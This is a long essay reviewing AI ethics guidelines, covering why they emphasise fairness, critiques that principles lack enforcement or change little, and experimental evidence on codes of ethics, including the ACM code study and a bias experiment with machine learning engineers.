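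Another problem is that Gilligan used "justice" for a way of reasoning, while in a guideline it names a topic. Someone might want to fix a biased CV tool because it breaks a rule or because they feel for the women it rejects, and the guideline would contain the word "fairness" either way.

The authors' professions may matter more than their sex. Hagendorff thought guidelines omitted AGI partly because most of their authors came from computer science or its applications rather than philosophy. Computer scientists might also prefer principles they can measure. But he did not count the authors' professions, so this explanation is also a guess.

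### Companies' interests

Some critics point instead to ethics washing, in which companies use ethical commitments to improve their reputation or avoid regulation without changing their conduct. Wagner wrote in 2018 that ethics had become "the new 'industry self-regulation'", an easy alternative for governments that were unable or unwilling to make rules. He described a conference at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly emphasised how ethical the company was, while blaming the British government for a case in which DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis.

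Ochigame explains why a company with this motive might choose fairness. A controversial technology can face no legal regulation, moderate regulation that requires technical adjustments, or restrictive regulation that limits or bans its use. Companies tend to support the first two because neither seriously threatens their profits. A company can meet a demand for unbiased face recognition with a technical adjustment and keep selling the product.

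Events in 2019 fit this account. San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley in California and Somerville in Massachusetts banned their own governments from using face recognition. Microsoft meanwhile lobbied, most notably in Washington state, for milder laws that would require tests for bias. Ochigame adds that large companies may even prefer such laws to having none, because they can more easily pay for specialised staff to comply.

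The companies' responses to the controversies of 2018 also did not match the objections. Employees and campaigners objected to work for the Pentagon, the police and ICE, and many wanted it to stop. The companies published principles and released tools for finding bias. IBM is very unlikely to have developed AI Fairness 360 in response to a story that broke the month the tool was released, because software takes time to build. The companies may have offered work on fairness because they already had it ready.

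Ochigame also describes a dispute inside the Partnership on AI, a group founded in 2016 by Microsoft, Google, DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Amazon. In late 2018 its staff drafted a statement on a California law that would replace cash bail and expand the use of risk scores like COMPAS. Ochigame and three colleagues at the Media Lab opposed using such scores to decide whom to jail before trial. One of them objected that the draft treated the issue as a technical problem that better data could solve. The final version acknowledged that many experts think nobody should be detained on a score alone, but concentrated on minimum requirements for responsible use. Ochigame notes that the founding companies gave up little with this concession, since none of the major firms in the group sold these tools.

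This account comes from an insider who quotes emails and meetings, but who is also an opponent in the dispute. Other accounts are consistent with this one. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, cites an ethnography of Silicon Valley whose researchers routinely heard people at ethics events describe ethics as a way to hold off government regulation. He also cites Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European expert group, who called its guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted, and deliberately vague". According to Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, corporate members of that group insisted that the term "red lines" could not appear in the document. But Taylor and Dencik found considerable variation in how companies use ethics, so a single motive is unlikely to explain them all.

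The motive explains what company guidelines leave out better than it explains the prominence of fairness. Company guidelines seldom include red lines, outside certification or a right to contest decisions, all of which would limit what a company can do. But if companies were responsible for the prominence of fairness, their guidelines should mention it more often than other authors' guidelines do, and surveys that compared guidelines by author found that they don't. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) summarises research in which companies favour words such as "safety", "trust" and "responsibility" and avoid the language of justice, which can seem more disruptive.

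Companies may have had more influence on what fairness means. Greene, Hoffmann and Stark objected that the statements of principles they examined concentrated on building fairness into machine learning and neglected structural injustice. In March 2019 Amazon and the US National Science Foundation co-sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness in AI, which encouraged the same emphasis by paying researchers to keep treating fairness as a problem within computer science. The programme can't explain why fairness became a leading principle, because it already was one by then.

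Copying makes it easier for a company to act on these interests. With a hundred published lists to choose from, a company can pick the principles that suit what it already does, which Floridi calls "ethics shopping".

Some critics have concluded that ethics itself is the problem. At an event in 2018, the human rights expert Philip Alston joked that he wanted to "strangle ethics". The legal scholar Bietti (2020) warns against this reaction in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*. In the version published in *Technology Ethics in Action*, she identifies three mistakes: treating law as separate from moral reasoning, equating ethics with corporate self-interest, and setting ethics against social justice. People who demand a law against harmful face recognition, for example, are also making a moral argument. Bietti agrees that corporate ethics programmes mostly serve the company, but she uses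 moral philosophy to reach that judgement.

Her warning applies to fairness as well. A company may promote fairness because it is cheaper than giving up a product, but women who apply for jobs are still better off if its CV tool stops marking them down.

### Why fairness rather than another subject

Ten of the 12 company guidelines in Rudschies and colleagues' sample included privacy, one more than included fairness, even though privacy is expensive for companies that sell advertising based on personal data. Low cost therefore can't be the only reason companies included a subject. Fairness and privacy both had technical methods, a recent scandal and an established body of law. Disinformation had had a scandal too, but largely lacked established law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, in the middle of the wave of guidelines.

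The GDPR also gives people a right to contest some fully automated decisions, but company guidelines hardly ever mention such a right. The companies' interests explain this omission better than the law does, since each complaint takes staff time and may force the company to reverse a decision.

Cynthia Dwork's account of her own work connects the two explanations. She told Ochigame that she had long been concerned about discriminatory advertising. Microsoft's managers encouraged her to study it because the company was developing a new advertising system, and a service "free of regulatory problems" would be profitable. In this case, anti-discrimination law made fairness commercially worthwhile.

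Existing law is the best supported of the five explanations for the focus on fairness in particular, although the direct evidence is mostly European. Copying certainly happened, and companies certainly used ethics to resist regulation, but these facts mainly explain why the same lists spread and why they leave out what they do. COMPAS and the later cases plausibly drew more attention to bias. The difference between male and female authors explains very little.

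## Arguments that principles and checklists do not change conduct

Many critics think that complying with a guideline does not change how people build AI. They mostly argue from features of guidelines, companies or human psychology that should make compliance ineffective, rather than measuring its effects.

Critics often treat three separate criticisms as one. If a company signs off its CV-screening tool and the tool still ranks women lower, each criticism implies a different reason.

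| Charge | What went wrong at the company | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The rules are too vague | The team wanted to comply but did not know how large a difference between men and women "fairness" allows | More specific requirements, or somebody with the authority to interpret the principle |
| Nobody enforces the rules | The team knew about the difference and released the tool anyway, because doing so cost nothing | Inspections, penalties, licences or a right to sue |
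| Rule-following is the wrong model of ethics | The team met every requirement, but nobody asked about career gaps because the list did not mention them | Better judgement, and the time and authority to use it |

Fixing one problem can leave the others unchanged or make them worse. A regulator will struggle to fine a company for breaching "be fair" if nobody has defined fairness. If the rule is precise and the fine is large, staff have a good reason to concentrate on the rule and ignore everything it doesn't cover.

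Alpsancar (2023), in *What is AI Ethics?*, distinguishes three things that companies do in the name of ethics. They set rules by publishing codes, enforce them by designing products around chosen values or hiring ethics staff, and check compliance through boards and audits. The word "enforce" can mislead, because it involves no punishment here. In a democracy, a parliament, a government and the courts share the corresponding tasks, whereas a company can do all three itself without involving the people its tools affect, such as job applicants.

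Self-regulation under these conditions may fail to give AI development any real direction, but Alpsancar goes too far in concluding that it must. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about removing posts, can change some outcomes even though Meta chose its remit, because Meta has promised to carry out its rulings on individual posts. Critics object that the board draws attention away from how Meta's algorithms choose what people see.

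### The comparison with medicine

AI guidelines borrowed much of their list of principles from medical ethics, so one way to predict their effect is to ask why principles work in medicine. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues as follows:

1. Principles influence doctors because medicine has common aims, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods of putting principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.
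2. AI development lacks all four.
3. Principles are therefore unlikely to influence AI developers as much as they influence doctors.

Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. An AI company owes this kind of duty mainly to its shareholders. In the CV example, the applicant is not even a customer. Mittelstadt thinks this makes ethical decisions a competitive process rather than a cooperative one.

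Medicine also has centuries of argument about what makes a good doctor, and it has revised its standards after disasters such as the Nazi experiments on prisoners. AI developers come from many disciplines, and the codes of their professional societies are shorter and more theoretical than medicine's.

Medicine also has established methods for applying its principles. Doctors seldom reason directly from "do no harm", because hospital policies, ethics committees and precedents have already turned it into something more specific. An AI team going from "be fair" to a particular metric has to make a new choice at every step, and Mittelstadt points out that agreement on the principle does not justify any of those choices. Finally, a negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, whereas the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, can only expel a member, who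 can then go on writing software.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim about medicine. In the Tuskegee study, American researchers left black men with syphilis untreated from 1932 to 1972, although the American Medical Association had adopted a code of ethics in 1847. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, five years before Beauchamp and Childress published their four principles, so it is hard to tell how much the principles added to legal control of research. Mittelstadt concedes that the principles have not been an unqualified success in medicine.

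The comparison also cannot show which of the four features matters most, because medicine has all of them and AI development has none. Accountancy is an intermediate case. It has licences, long-established norms and legal liability, but the company under audit pays the auditor. Arthur Andersen, the firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts, collapsed in 2002. Its failure suggests that norms and penalties may not be enough where aims conflict, as they do between an AI company and the people its product judges.

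Since 2019, the EU has passed the AI Act, which imposes legal duties on developers of high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, but does not make those developers a licensed profession.

Principles could influence AI developers less than they influence doctors and still have some effect. Like almost any single measure, they cannot guarantee ethical AI on their own.

### Vague principles

In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. Munn considers them meaningless because words like "fairness" and "sustainability" have many conflicting meanings, so a company can pick whichever meaning its product already satisfies and claim to comply without changing anything. Munn notes that even the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI in the name of sustainability.

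This shows that a company can comply with a vague principle without changing its product, but not that companies usually do. Vague words like "unfair" also have some meaning. Amazon's hiring tool, which marked down CVs containing the word "women's", would be unfair in almost any ordinary sense.

The philosopher Björn Lundgren defended guidelines in a reply to Munn, arguing that a principle can be useful because it is general. Since no tool can satisfy every fairness metric when base rates differ, a guideline that set one metric for all uses would often set the wrong one. He thinks guidelines should instead name the value and require each team to choose a measure, apply it and disclose which one it chose.

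Lundgren's main example is a guideline with more than 70 requirements under seven principles. One of them covers the trade-off between a system's performance and how well people can explain its decisions. According to the guideline, performance may matter more in healthcare and explanation more in policing, while both matter about equally in recruitment. This would give the CV team more guidance than the word "transparency" alone.

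Lundgren holds that a requirement is specific enough if a person who is not an ethicist can tell whether a team has met it. Some of his examples don't meet this standard. One requires a culture that "strongly promotes ethical behavior", and two inspectors could easily disagree about whether a company has one. He accuses Munn of cherry-picking bad guidelines, but he relies heavily on a single good one. He shows that guidelines can be specific, which answers the charge that they must be meaningless, but it doesn't follow that specific guidelines change what people do.

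Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics as a Service*, defend general principles by comparing them to a constitution. People don't expect a country's constitution to help directly in regulating medical appliances, because more detailed laws do that. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a country has a legislature to write the detailed laws and courts to interpret them, while a company has no equivalent bodies for its AI principles unless somebody creates them.

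Software tools and questionnaires are supposed to fill this gap, but Morley and colleagues found in an earlier review that nearly all were either too flexible or too strict. A team can use a flexible tool to justify whatever it already planned to do. A strict tool imposes one interpretation even where people reasonably disagree, or where a hospital and a school need different ones. Many tools can detect a biased dataset but offer little help in correcting it.

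Another possible remedy is to appoint an independent board to interpret the principles. *From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) proposes this for military AI. The board's members would come from different backgrounds, and they would work out what each principle requires at each stage of a system's life and how to balance the principles for that system's purpose. A board could do the same for the CV tool, and its rulings could build up into precedents like those hospitals have, but the company would still need a reason to follow them.

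### Missing enforcement and the pull of profit

Hagendorff argued in 2020 that companies have little reason to follow ethics guidelines. The only penalties for ignoring them are damage to reputation and exclusion from professional bodies, and both are weak. He cites the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who likened ethics to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental airplane. In Hagendorff's account, companies decide mainly by economic logic, and skipping ethical questions is easiest in a business that depends on speed. When ethics and profit conflict, companies will therefore usually choose profit.

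To explain this, Hagendorff draws on the systems theory of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. In this theory, modern society consists of systems such as the economy, science and law, each with its own standards for decisions. On this view, a moral objection has little effect inside a company until somebody expresses it as a financial cost.

There are counterexamples, and Hagendorff mentions one himself. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a military programme, after its employees protested. He answers that fear for the company's reputation could explain the withdrawal. He may be right, but if every apparently ethical decision is treated as an economic one, no evidence could count against the theory.

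A better test is whether the same company behaves worse where the risk of punishment is lower, which Floridi calls "ethics shirking". EngageMedia's *Problems in putting principles into practice* gives the example of contractors in the Philippines who moderate content for Facebook and YouTube in poor conditions for low pay. But it adds that moderators in the United States face the same problems, so the example doesn't show that conditions vary with the risk of punishment.

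The argument also covers only cases where ethics and profit conflict. An employer that buys a biased CV tool may face a lawsuit, so the tool's developer has a commercial reason to fix the bias. Even an unenforced guideline could change conduct here by alerting the developer to the problem.

O'Hara (2026) observes in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics* that there is "no legal demand to be ethical". Discrimination law is an exception, so lack of enforcement is a weaker objection to guidelines' fairness requirements than to most of their other requirements.

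Munn similarly calls principles toothless. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review its AI work, but gave it no power to stop a project. Lundgren answers that a lack of enforcement is a fault in the surrounding institutions rather than in the guideline. He points to the CE mark, which manufacturers put on products sold in the EU to declare that the products meet European requirements. For many products, the manufacturer checks compliance itself.

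The CE mark supports the case for enforcement more than the case against it. Manufacturers may check their own products, but the law requires them to declare that the products comply, and authorities can remove unsafe products from sale. Lundgren also suggests that companies could make binding public commitments to a guideline and become liable for breaking them. The United States already has a similar remedy, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about their practices. This remedy works only for specific promises, because a company could rarely be punished for breaking a vague promise to "value fairness".

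Mittelstadt proposes licensing developers of high-risk AI, beginning with systems such as face recognition for the police. A licensed data scientist who refused to approve a biased tool could appeal to a professional body, and the company could not give the job to someone without a licence. But large teams in several countries build these systems, and it is often impossible to trace a fault to one person. Mittelstadt also calls for an ethics of organisations, both for this reason and because a professional code directs attention to the developer's behaviour and away from the business model.

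He cites a meta-analysis which found that codes affect behaviour only when organisations enforce them and make them part of their culture. If that is right, lack of enforcement is a serious defect, but one that organisations can correct.

### Decoupling and symbolic compliance

Enforcement can also fail if the inspector looks only at paperwork. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how an organisation can adopt a policy and carry on as before. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

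1. Organisations need the approval of outsiders, so they adopt the offices and procedures that a respectable organisation is expected to have.
2. These procedures often fit badly with the daily work, and following them strictly would be slow and expensive.
3. Organisations therefore keep the procedures separate from the work and avoid inspecting the work too closely.

This separation is called decoupling and, unlike ethics washing, it doesn't require any intent to deceive. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) describes companies as coalitions of people who cooperate and compete. At the company with the CV tool, an ethics officer might write the fairness policy in good faith while a product manager, also in good faith, works to a launch date that leaves no time to apply it.

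Responsibility for a product's effects on society can disappear between engineers, managers and ethicists, which Schiff and colleagues call the "many hands" problem. Engineers may think their job is to make the product work and that managers will consider its social effects. Managers may think their job is to earn revenue. The ethicist may have only an advisory role.

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar pattern in employers' responses to civil rights law. The law prohibited discrimination but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers created anti-discrimination offices, written policies and complaint procedures, which showed attention to the law whether or not they improved anyone's treatment. Edelman called such measures symbolic structures and found that judges increasingly accepted them as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. Courts might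 also come to accept a completed AI questionnaire as evidence of compliance.

Decoupling explains how organisations can comply without changing what they do, but it does not establish that formal structures never change conduct. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly tested several such structures in a 2006 study of 708 American workplaces. Diversity training and diversity evaluations did least to increase the share of white women and black people in management. Making particular people responsible for diversity, through a plan, a committee or dedicated staff, had the broadest effect, and the other programmes worked better where an employer had done this. The researchers did not assign the programmes at random, so employers that appointed such staff may have been more committed to diversity to begin with.

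To remedy decoupling, the company could therefore make a named person responsible for how the CV tool treats men and women, and an inspector could test the tool instead of reading the file. More enforcement alone would not be enough, because a larger fine for leaving the questionnaire blank would only produce more completed questionnaires.

### People who know the rule and break it

Another argument concerns individuals rather than rules and organisations. In the 1980s the psychologist James Rest divided moral behaviour into four parts: noticing that a situation raises a moral question, judging what is right, wanting to do it, and carrying it out. A guideline mainly helps with judging what is right, so a person who knows the rule can still fail at any of the other three.

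People can fail to notice the moral side of a decision when they see it as a technical or business matter, which Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick called "ethical fading." The data scientist on the CV project might see a high false negative rate for women as a number to improve in the next version and overlook that qualified women are losing interviews this month. Munn similarly argues that AI workers operate in an "a-ethical" space, where the question of whether to break ethical rules never comes up.

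People who do notice may excuse themselves. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this moral disengagement and described several ways people do it, including using mild words for harmful acts, shifting responsibility to a superior, spreading it across a group and playing down the consequences. On the CV project, the data scientist could reason that the recruiter makes the final decision, and the recruiter that the tool is objective.

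AI work makes unethical conduct easier to excuse. Mittelstadt notes that developers may never see the effects of their choices, and that distance from the people harmed makes unethical conduct more likely. Hagendorff adds that very general guidelines encourage people to leave responsibility to somebody else.

This is a good argument against relying on people to remember principles, but a poor one against checklists, which can remind people of questions they would otherwise miss. In 2009 researchers reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals introduced a surgical checklist. A 2014 study of 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, found no significant fall in deaths after they adopted checklists, so the benefit may depend on how seriously staff use them. The surgical checklist also covers definite actions, such as confirming the patient's identity, whereas a team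 can much more easily say it has "considered" diversity without doing anything.

Checking can even make ethical fading worse. In experiments published in 1999, Tenbrunsel and Messick found that people cooperated less under a weak penalty for not cooperating than under no penalty. The penalty seemed to turn an ethical decision into a business one, in which people compared the cost of complying with the cost of getting caught.

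Findings like these support the charge that rule-following is the wrong model of ethics. Hagendorff objects to ethics as a "tick-box exercise" and wants to add an approach based on character and responsibility. Alpsancar wants institutions that give people room to deliberate. Morley and colleagues also hold that applying ethics takes judgement about each case, and warn that a test which a team completes once and then forgets can create a false sense of security. They recommend asking ethical questions when a team decides what to build, while it builds the system, and after release.

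But a person can follow rules thoughtfully. Beauchamp and Childress expected doctors to weigh their principles, and a judge who applies a statute does more than tick boxes. Rules also help the people affected by a decision. A rejected applicant can point to a rule the company broke, but would find it much harder to complain that the data scientist lacked empathy. The criticism is strongest against approaches that end once a form is complete, and much weaker against rules in general.

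Munn also argues that principles are isolated. Universities teach future developers little ethics and the industry's culture is often sexist and racist, so a code about a product leaves the causes of harm in place. Lundgren replies that some guidelines already require an ethical workplace culture and the involvement of affected groups. Many guidelines also include Munn's own proposals, such as audits and consulting minorities. The reply is fair as a point about what guidelines contain, but a company can't create an ethical culture merely by requiring one. Changing hiring, promotion and training would take longer than assessing any single tool.

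### Indirect effects on culture, law and contracts

A guideline that has no effect on the first team to read it may still affect later teams. Elizabeth Seger, a researcher in AI governance, argues that principles have two functions and that critics have concentrated on one, which is to provide a starting point for more detailed rules. Mittelstadt finds principles inadequate for this purpose. Principles can also change a profession's culture by giving people a shared vocabulary and making some conduct embarrassing.

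Seger uses informed consent as an example. A doctor who believes in patient autonomy will make sure the patient understands the treatment, while one who thinks the doctor knows best will do the legal minimum. Doctors under the same rule therefore act differently depending on their values. Seger concludes that AI governance needs both binding rules and principles, much as Calderón and colleagues concluded that business needs both compliance and integrity.

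This explains how principles could help, but the medical example does not isolate their effect. In the years when attitudes changed, American courts were also requiring doctors to tell patients about risks, most famously in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), so doctors may have come to respect autonomy partly because patients could sue.

The influence of guidelines on law is easier to document. Burri, in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that ethical norms on AI spread into the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI law. The preamble to the final AI Act of 2024 cites the 2019 guidelines and their seven principles. The Act requires human oversight, robustness, data quality and transparency for high-risk systems, all of which have counterparts in the guidelines. For most systems, it leaves environmental sustainability to voluntary codes.

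Mittelstadt wrote in 2019 that a principled approach could count as a success if AI ethics led to a unified legal framework with clear duties towards users and the people whose data AI systems use. The AI Act partly provides such a framework. But the EU already had data protection and product safety laws to build on, and might have regulated AI without the guidelines. Their influence on what the Act covers is clearer than their influence on whether the EU passed it. This is compatible with companies using ethics to resist regulation, since a document can help to delay a law and later help to shape it.

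A buyer can make a principle binding sooner than a legislature can, by writing it into a contract. In 2020 the city of Amsterdam published standard contract terms for buying algorithmic systems that require suppliers to give the city information about how their systems work. If a large employer's contract for the CV tool limited differences in error rates, the developer would have to meet the limit or lose the sale. Such terms can make a principle both specific and enforceable, but they depend on a customer who cares about the result and can test it.

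Published principles also give employees and journalists something to hold a company to. When Google removed its promise not to build weapons, reporters could compare the old and new versions of its principles and ask why, but publishing the promise had not stopped Google from removing it.

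## Experiments on codes of ethics

Researchers can test whether a code of ethics changes what people do by showing it to a randomly chosen group and comparing their decisions with those of people who weren't shown it. This avoids a common problem with surveys, where companies with a code may differ in many other ways from companies without one. Hagendorff relied on one such experiment in 2020 when he wrote that the effectiveness of ethics codes is "almost zero".

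### Eleven decisions by software developers

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of ethics of the ACM, the professional society for computing. They recruited 63 undergraduates from a software engineering course and 105 professional US developers with at least five years' experience.

All participants read about a fictional company that they had just joined as lead developer. The control group (34 students and 56 professionals) read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other group (29 students and 49 professionals) read that the backbone was the ACM code. This second group also saw a short version of the code and could open the full text in a separate tab.

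Each person then answered 11 vignettes, short descriptions of situations that call for a decision. The researchers took seven from questions that programmers had posted on an online forum about topics such as collecting user data, reporting problems and being honest with customers. They adapted the other four from an older study of business students. They had tested 21 vignettes on nine graduate students and favoured those that divided opinion, because a code of ethics cannot improve an answer that everyone already gets right.

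One of McNamara and colleagues' vignettes resembles a dispute between the self-driving car company Waymo and its rival Uber, which began after an engineer took Waymo's code home. In the vignette, a developer will miss a deadline if they work only normal hours, but may not take the office computer home. Participants can choose to copy the data to a personal hard drive, stay late at work, or answer "unsure". In another vignette, which resembles the Volkswagen emissions scandal, participants say whether the developer would write software that evades a test.

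The researchers compared the two groups' answers on each vignette rather than giving each person an ethics score. Answers could be either of two actions or "unsure", and the researchers used a test that ranks all the answers and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. They analysed students and professionals separately. Eleven independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have a 43% chance of producing at least one false positive, so they corrected for this with a stricter threshold.

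They found no significant difference on any vignette, for students or professionals. These are the results for the two vignettes based on news stories:

| Choice | Students with the code | Students without | Professionals with the code | Professionals without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the data to a personal drive | 0 of 29 | 1 of 34 | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |
| Write the test-evading software | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |

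The researchers tested whether the students had ignored the code, which could explain why it made no difference. They had tracked visits to the web page with the company's description, so they repeated the analysis with only the students who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the page. This excluded two students, and they again found no difference. They could not run this test for the professionals, whose visits they did not track for privacy reasons.

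McNamara and colleagues did find that none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. They suggest that developers may make better decisions if they see how their choices resemble notorious cases. But the study didn't randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and students who follow such news may care more about ethics anyway.

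### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

The experiment was too small to support Hagendorff's "almost zero". With about 52 professionals in each group and a 5% significance threshold, it had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if that effect was about 0.55 standard deviations or more. If half of the control group would choose an unethical option, the code would have to reduce that share to about a quarter to have an effect that large. For the students, the effect would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations.

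The correction for 11 tests makes small effects even harder to detect. In one vignette about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals with the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those without. This gap has a p-value of about 0.02, which would be significant in a single test but is not after the correction. It may well be due to chance, since the students showed almost no gap on the same vignette (45% and 47%).

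The vignette on test-evading software shows how uncertain the results are. The share of professionals willing to write it was 5 percentage points higher with the code than without, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 points lower to 24 points higher. The code is therefore unlikely to have halved the share, but the data are consistent with a reduction from 38% to 28%, which a company would value.

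Some vignettes also left little room for improvement. Only 6 of the 56 professionals in the control group said they would copy the data to a personal drive. Even if nobody given the code had said so, the difference would not have met the corrected significance threshold unless other vignettes had also produced strong results. Combining each person's 11 answers into one score would probably have made the experiment more sensitive, but the researchers would have had to decide which answer to each vignette was the ethical one.

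The experiment compared the ACM code with a sentence about strong ethical standards, which the control group received and which may have had an effect of its own. Some people in the control group may have known the code already, since 39 of the 105 professionals knew that the ACM had one.

People's answers to a questionnaire can differ from what they do at work, where they face deadlines and pressure from managers. A code might have less effect under that pressure, or it might have more, because a developer can cite it as a reason to refuse an instruction. The experiment could not test this because its participants had no managers.

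AI ethics guidelines also differ from the ACM code in content and in how organisations use them. The ACM code covers computing in general, and participants in the experiment saw it once, shortly before answering. The company with the CV-screening tool would work through a questionnaire about that particular product, probably over several meetings. The experiment did not test whether this works better or worse.

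A company that only gives its developers a general code should not expect their decisions to change dramatically. Whether it should expect a small change is still an open question. Some accounts of the research are less careful about this than the researchers were. The title of NC State's 2018 press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, states that there is no effect, but in the text Emerson Murphy-Hill says only that the team was "unable to find any effect".

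### Codes and moral reminders in other fields

Hagendorff's reading also leaves out earlier research. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies, mostly of managers and businesses, in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code. One of these is a laboratory experiment that Harvey Hegarty and Henry Sims published in 1979. They also cite two studies that found no significant effect, including Margaret Anne Cleek and Sherry Lynn Leonard's 1998 study of business students, the model for McNamara and colleagues' own study.

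The count of six studies against two does not prove that codes work, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and because some of these studies surveyed employees instead of assigning a code at random.

In 1996 Susan Harrington found that codes of ethics had little effect on whether information systems employees would misuse computers, for example by writing viruses or breaking into other systems. The employees' tendency to deny responsibility for their actions mattered more, which fits Bandura's account of moral disengagement.

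A code might work by reminding people of standards they already hold. Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported an influential test of moral reminders in 2008. They asked students to find pairs of numbers adding up to exactly 10 in a series of grids, with a chance of earning $10 for each grid they claimed to have solved. Some students kept their worksheets, so they could exaggerate without getting caught. Among these students, those who had first tried to recall ten books from high school claimed 4.22 grids on average, while those who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed 2.77, a difference of 0.48 standard deviations.

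Other laboratories repeated the experiment and did not reproduce the effect. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) combined results from 19 laboratories and 4,674 students, using a procedure that the original researchers had approved. Among students who could cheat, those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 more grids on average than those who had recalled books. This difference was 0.04 standard deviations, opposite to the predicted direction, and the 95% confidence interval excluded any benefit larger than 0.04 standard deviations. Results varied between laboratories no more than chance would explain, and students' religiousness made no significant difference.

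This null result is much more informative than the one for the ACM code because the samples were much larger. But there may have been little cheating for the reminder to prevent. Students who had recalled books claimed only 0.15 more grids when they could cheat than when they could not, a difference that was not significant. Verschuere and colleagues also compared the claims with the number of grids that students who could not cheat had verifiably solved. This comparison showed more sign of cheating, but the gap was larger after the Commandments than after the books.

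Reading a professional code is also very different from recalling the Ten Commandments, because a code can tell people something new, such as what to do with a customer's data. The replication is evidence against the idea that a brief, general reminder of morality makes people more honest, but it did not test whether specific instructions help.

Research on signatures has a similar history and bears on the CV company's sign-off. In 2012 a team that included Mazar and Ariely reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. In 2020 the same team and two colleagues reported that they had found no such effect in further experiments. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after other researchers found evidence that part of its data was fabricated.

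### Having a code and enforcing it

Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño published a meta-analysis in 2010 of more than 30 years of research on unethical choices at work. They treated having a code of ethics and enforcing it as separate factors. According to *Effective, but not all the time*, an experimental study of how to design a code, the meta-analysis found that having a code was associated with less ethical intentions and behaviour, while enforcement was associated with more ethical behaviour.

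It would be surprising if codes themselves made people behave worse. A company may write a code because its staff have already misbehaved, or because it works in an industry with many temptations. Most codes are also so old or so familiar that employees may hardly think about them.

The result for enforcement could also be partly misleading. In many studies in this field, the same employees report both how strictly their company enforces its code and how people behave there, so both answers may partly reflect their opinion of the company. *Good apples in good barrels*, which studied how enforcement affects different kinds of people, notes that the meta-analytic conclusion rests on few studies. It also found that conscientious people respond more to enforcement. If so, enforcement may have less effect on the less conscientious people whom a company most needs to restrain.

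Another meta-analysis, the doctoral dissertation *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, found that codes themselves significantly improved ethical decisions and behaviour, as did enforcement and support from top management. The two reviews therefore differ on whether having a code is enough to help, but both found that enforcing it does.

This gives some support to critics who think guidelines fail because nobody enforces them, and it counts against the broader claim that rules cannot change conduct. But weak enforcement can backfire, as it did in Tenbrunsel and Messick's experiments.

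### An experiment with AI engineers

Few researchers have run randomised experiments on people who build AI, and no published trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare practitioners' work with and without an ethics guideline. A 2020 experiment comes closest, but it tested reminders and technical advice instead of a guideline.

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine learning engineers each write a program that predicted people's mathematics scores from the biographical details on a job application, a task much like building the CV tool. Most were taking a university machine learning course, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers. The researchers then ran the programs on 20,000 new people whose real test scores they knew, so they could measure each program's errors directly instead of asking the engineers what they would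 do.

They assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

- One group received training data from an unrepresentative sample of people, as companies often do when they have records only for the people they hired.
- Another received data without this problem.
- A third received the unrepresentative data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The last received the unrepresentative data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for such samples.

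The reminder made the predictions more accurate, but mostly by reducing variance (errors that scatter in both directions) rather than bias (errors that lean consistently one way). In the CV example, a similar reminder might lead the team to build a generally better tool that still underrated women. This is perhaps because the engineers took more care after reading the reminder but did not know how to correct the underlying problem.

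Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias. But most engineers who received it did not follow its advice, and they wrote worse programs than engineers who received only the reminder. In this experiment, specific guidance, which is often proposed as a remedy for vague principles, helped only the people who could apply it. A company that attached a technical annex to its fairness principle would need to check that its engineers could use it.

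Better data helped most. Cowgill and colleagues attribute most of the bias to the training data. They attribute about a third of the benefit of better data to the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to incentives when the data was good. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers wrote less biased programs. This is another reason to doubt that changing who writes or applies a guideline would be enough to change the result.

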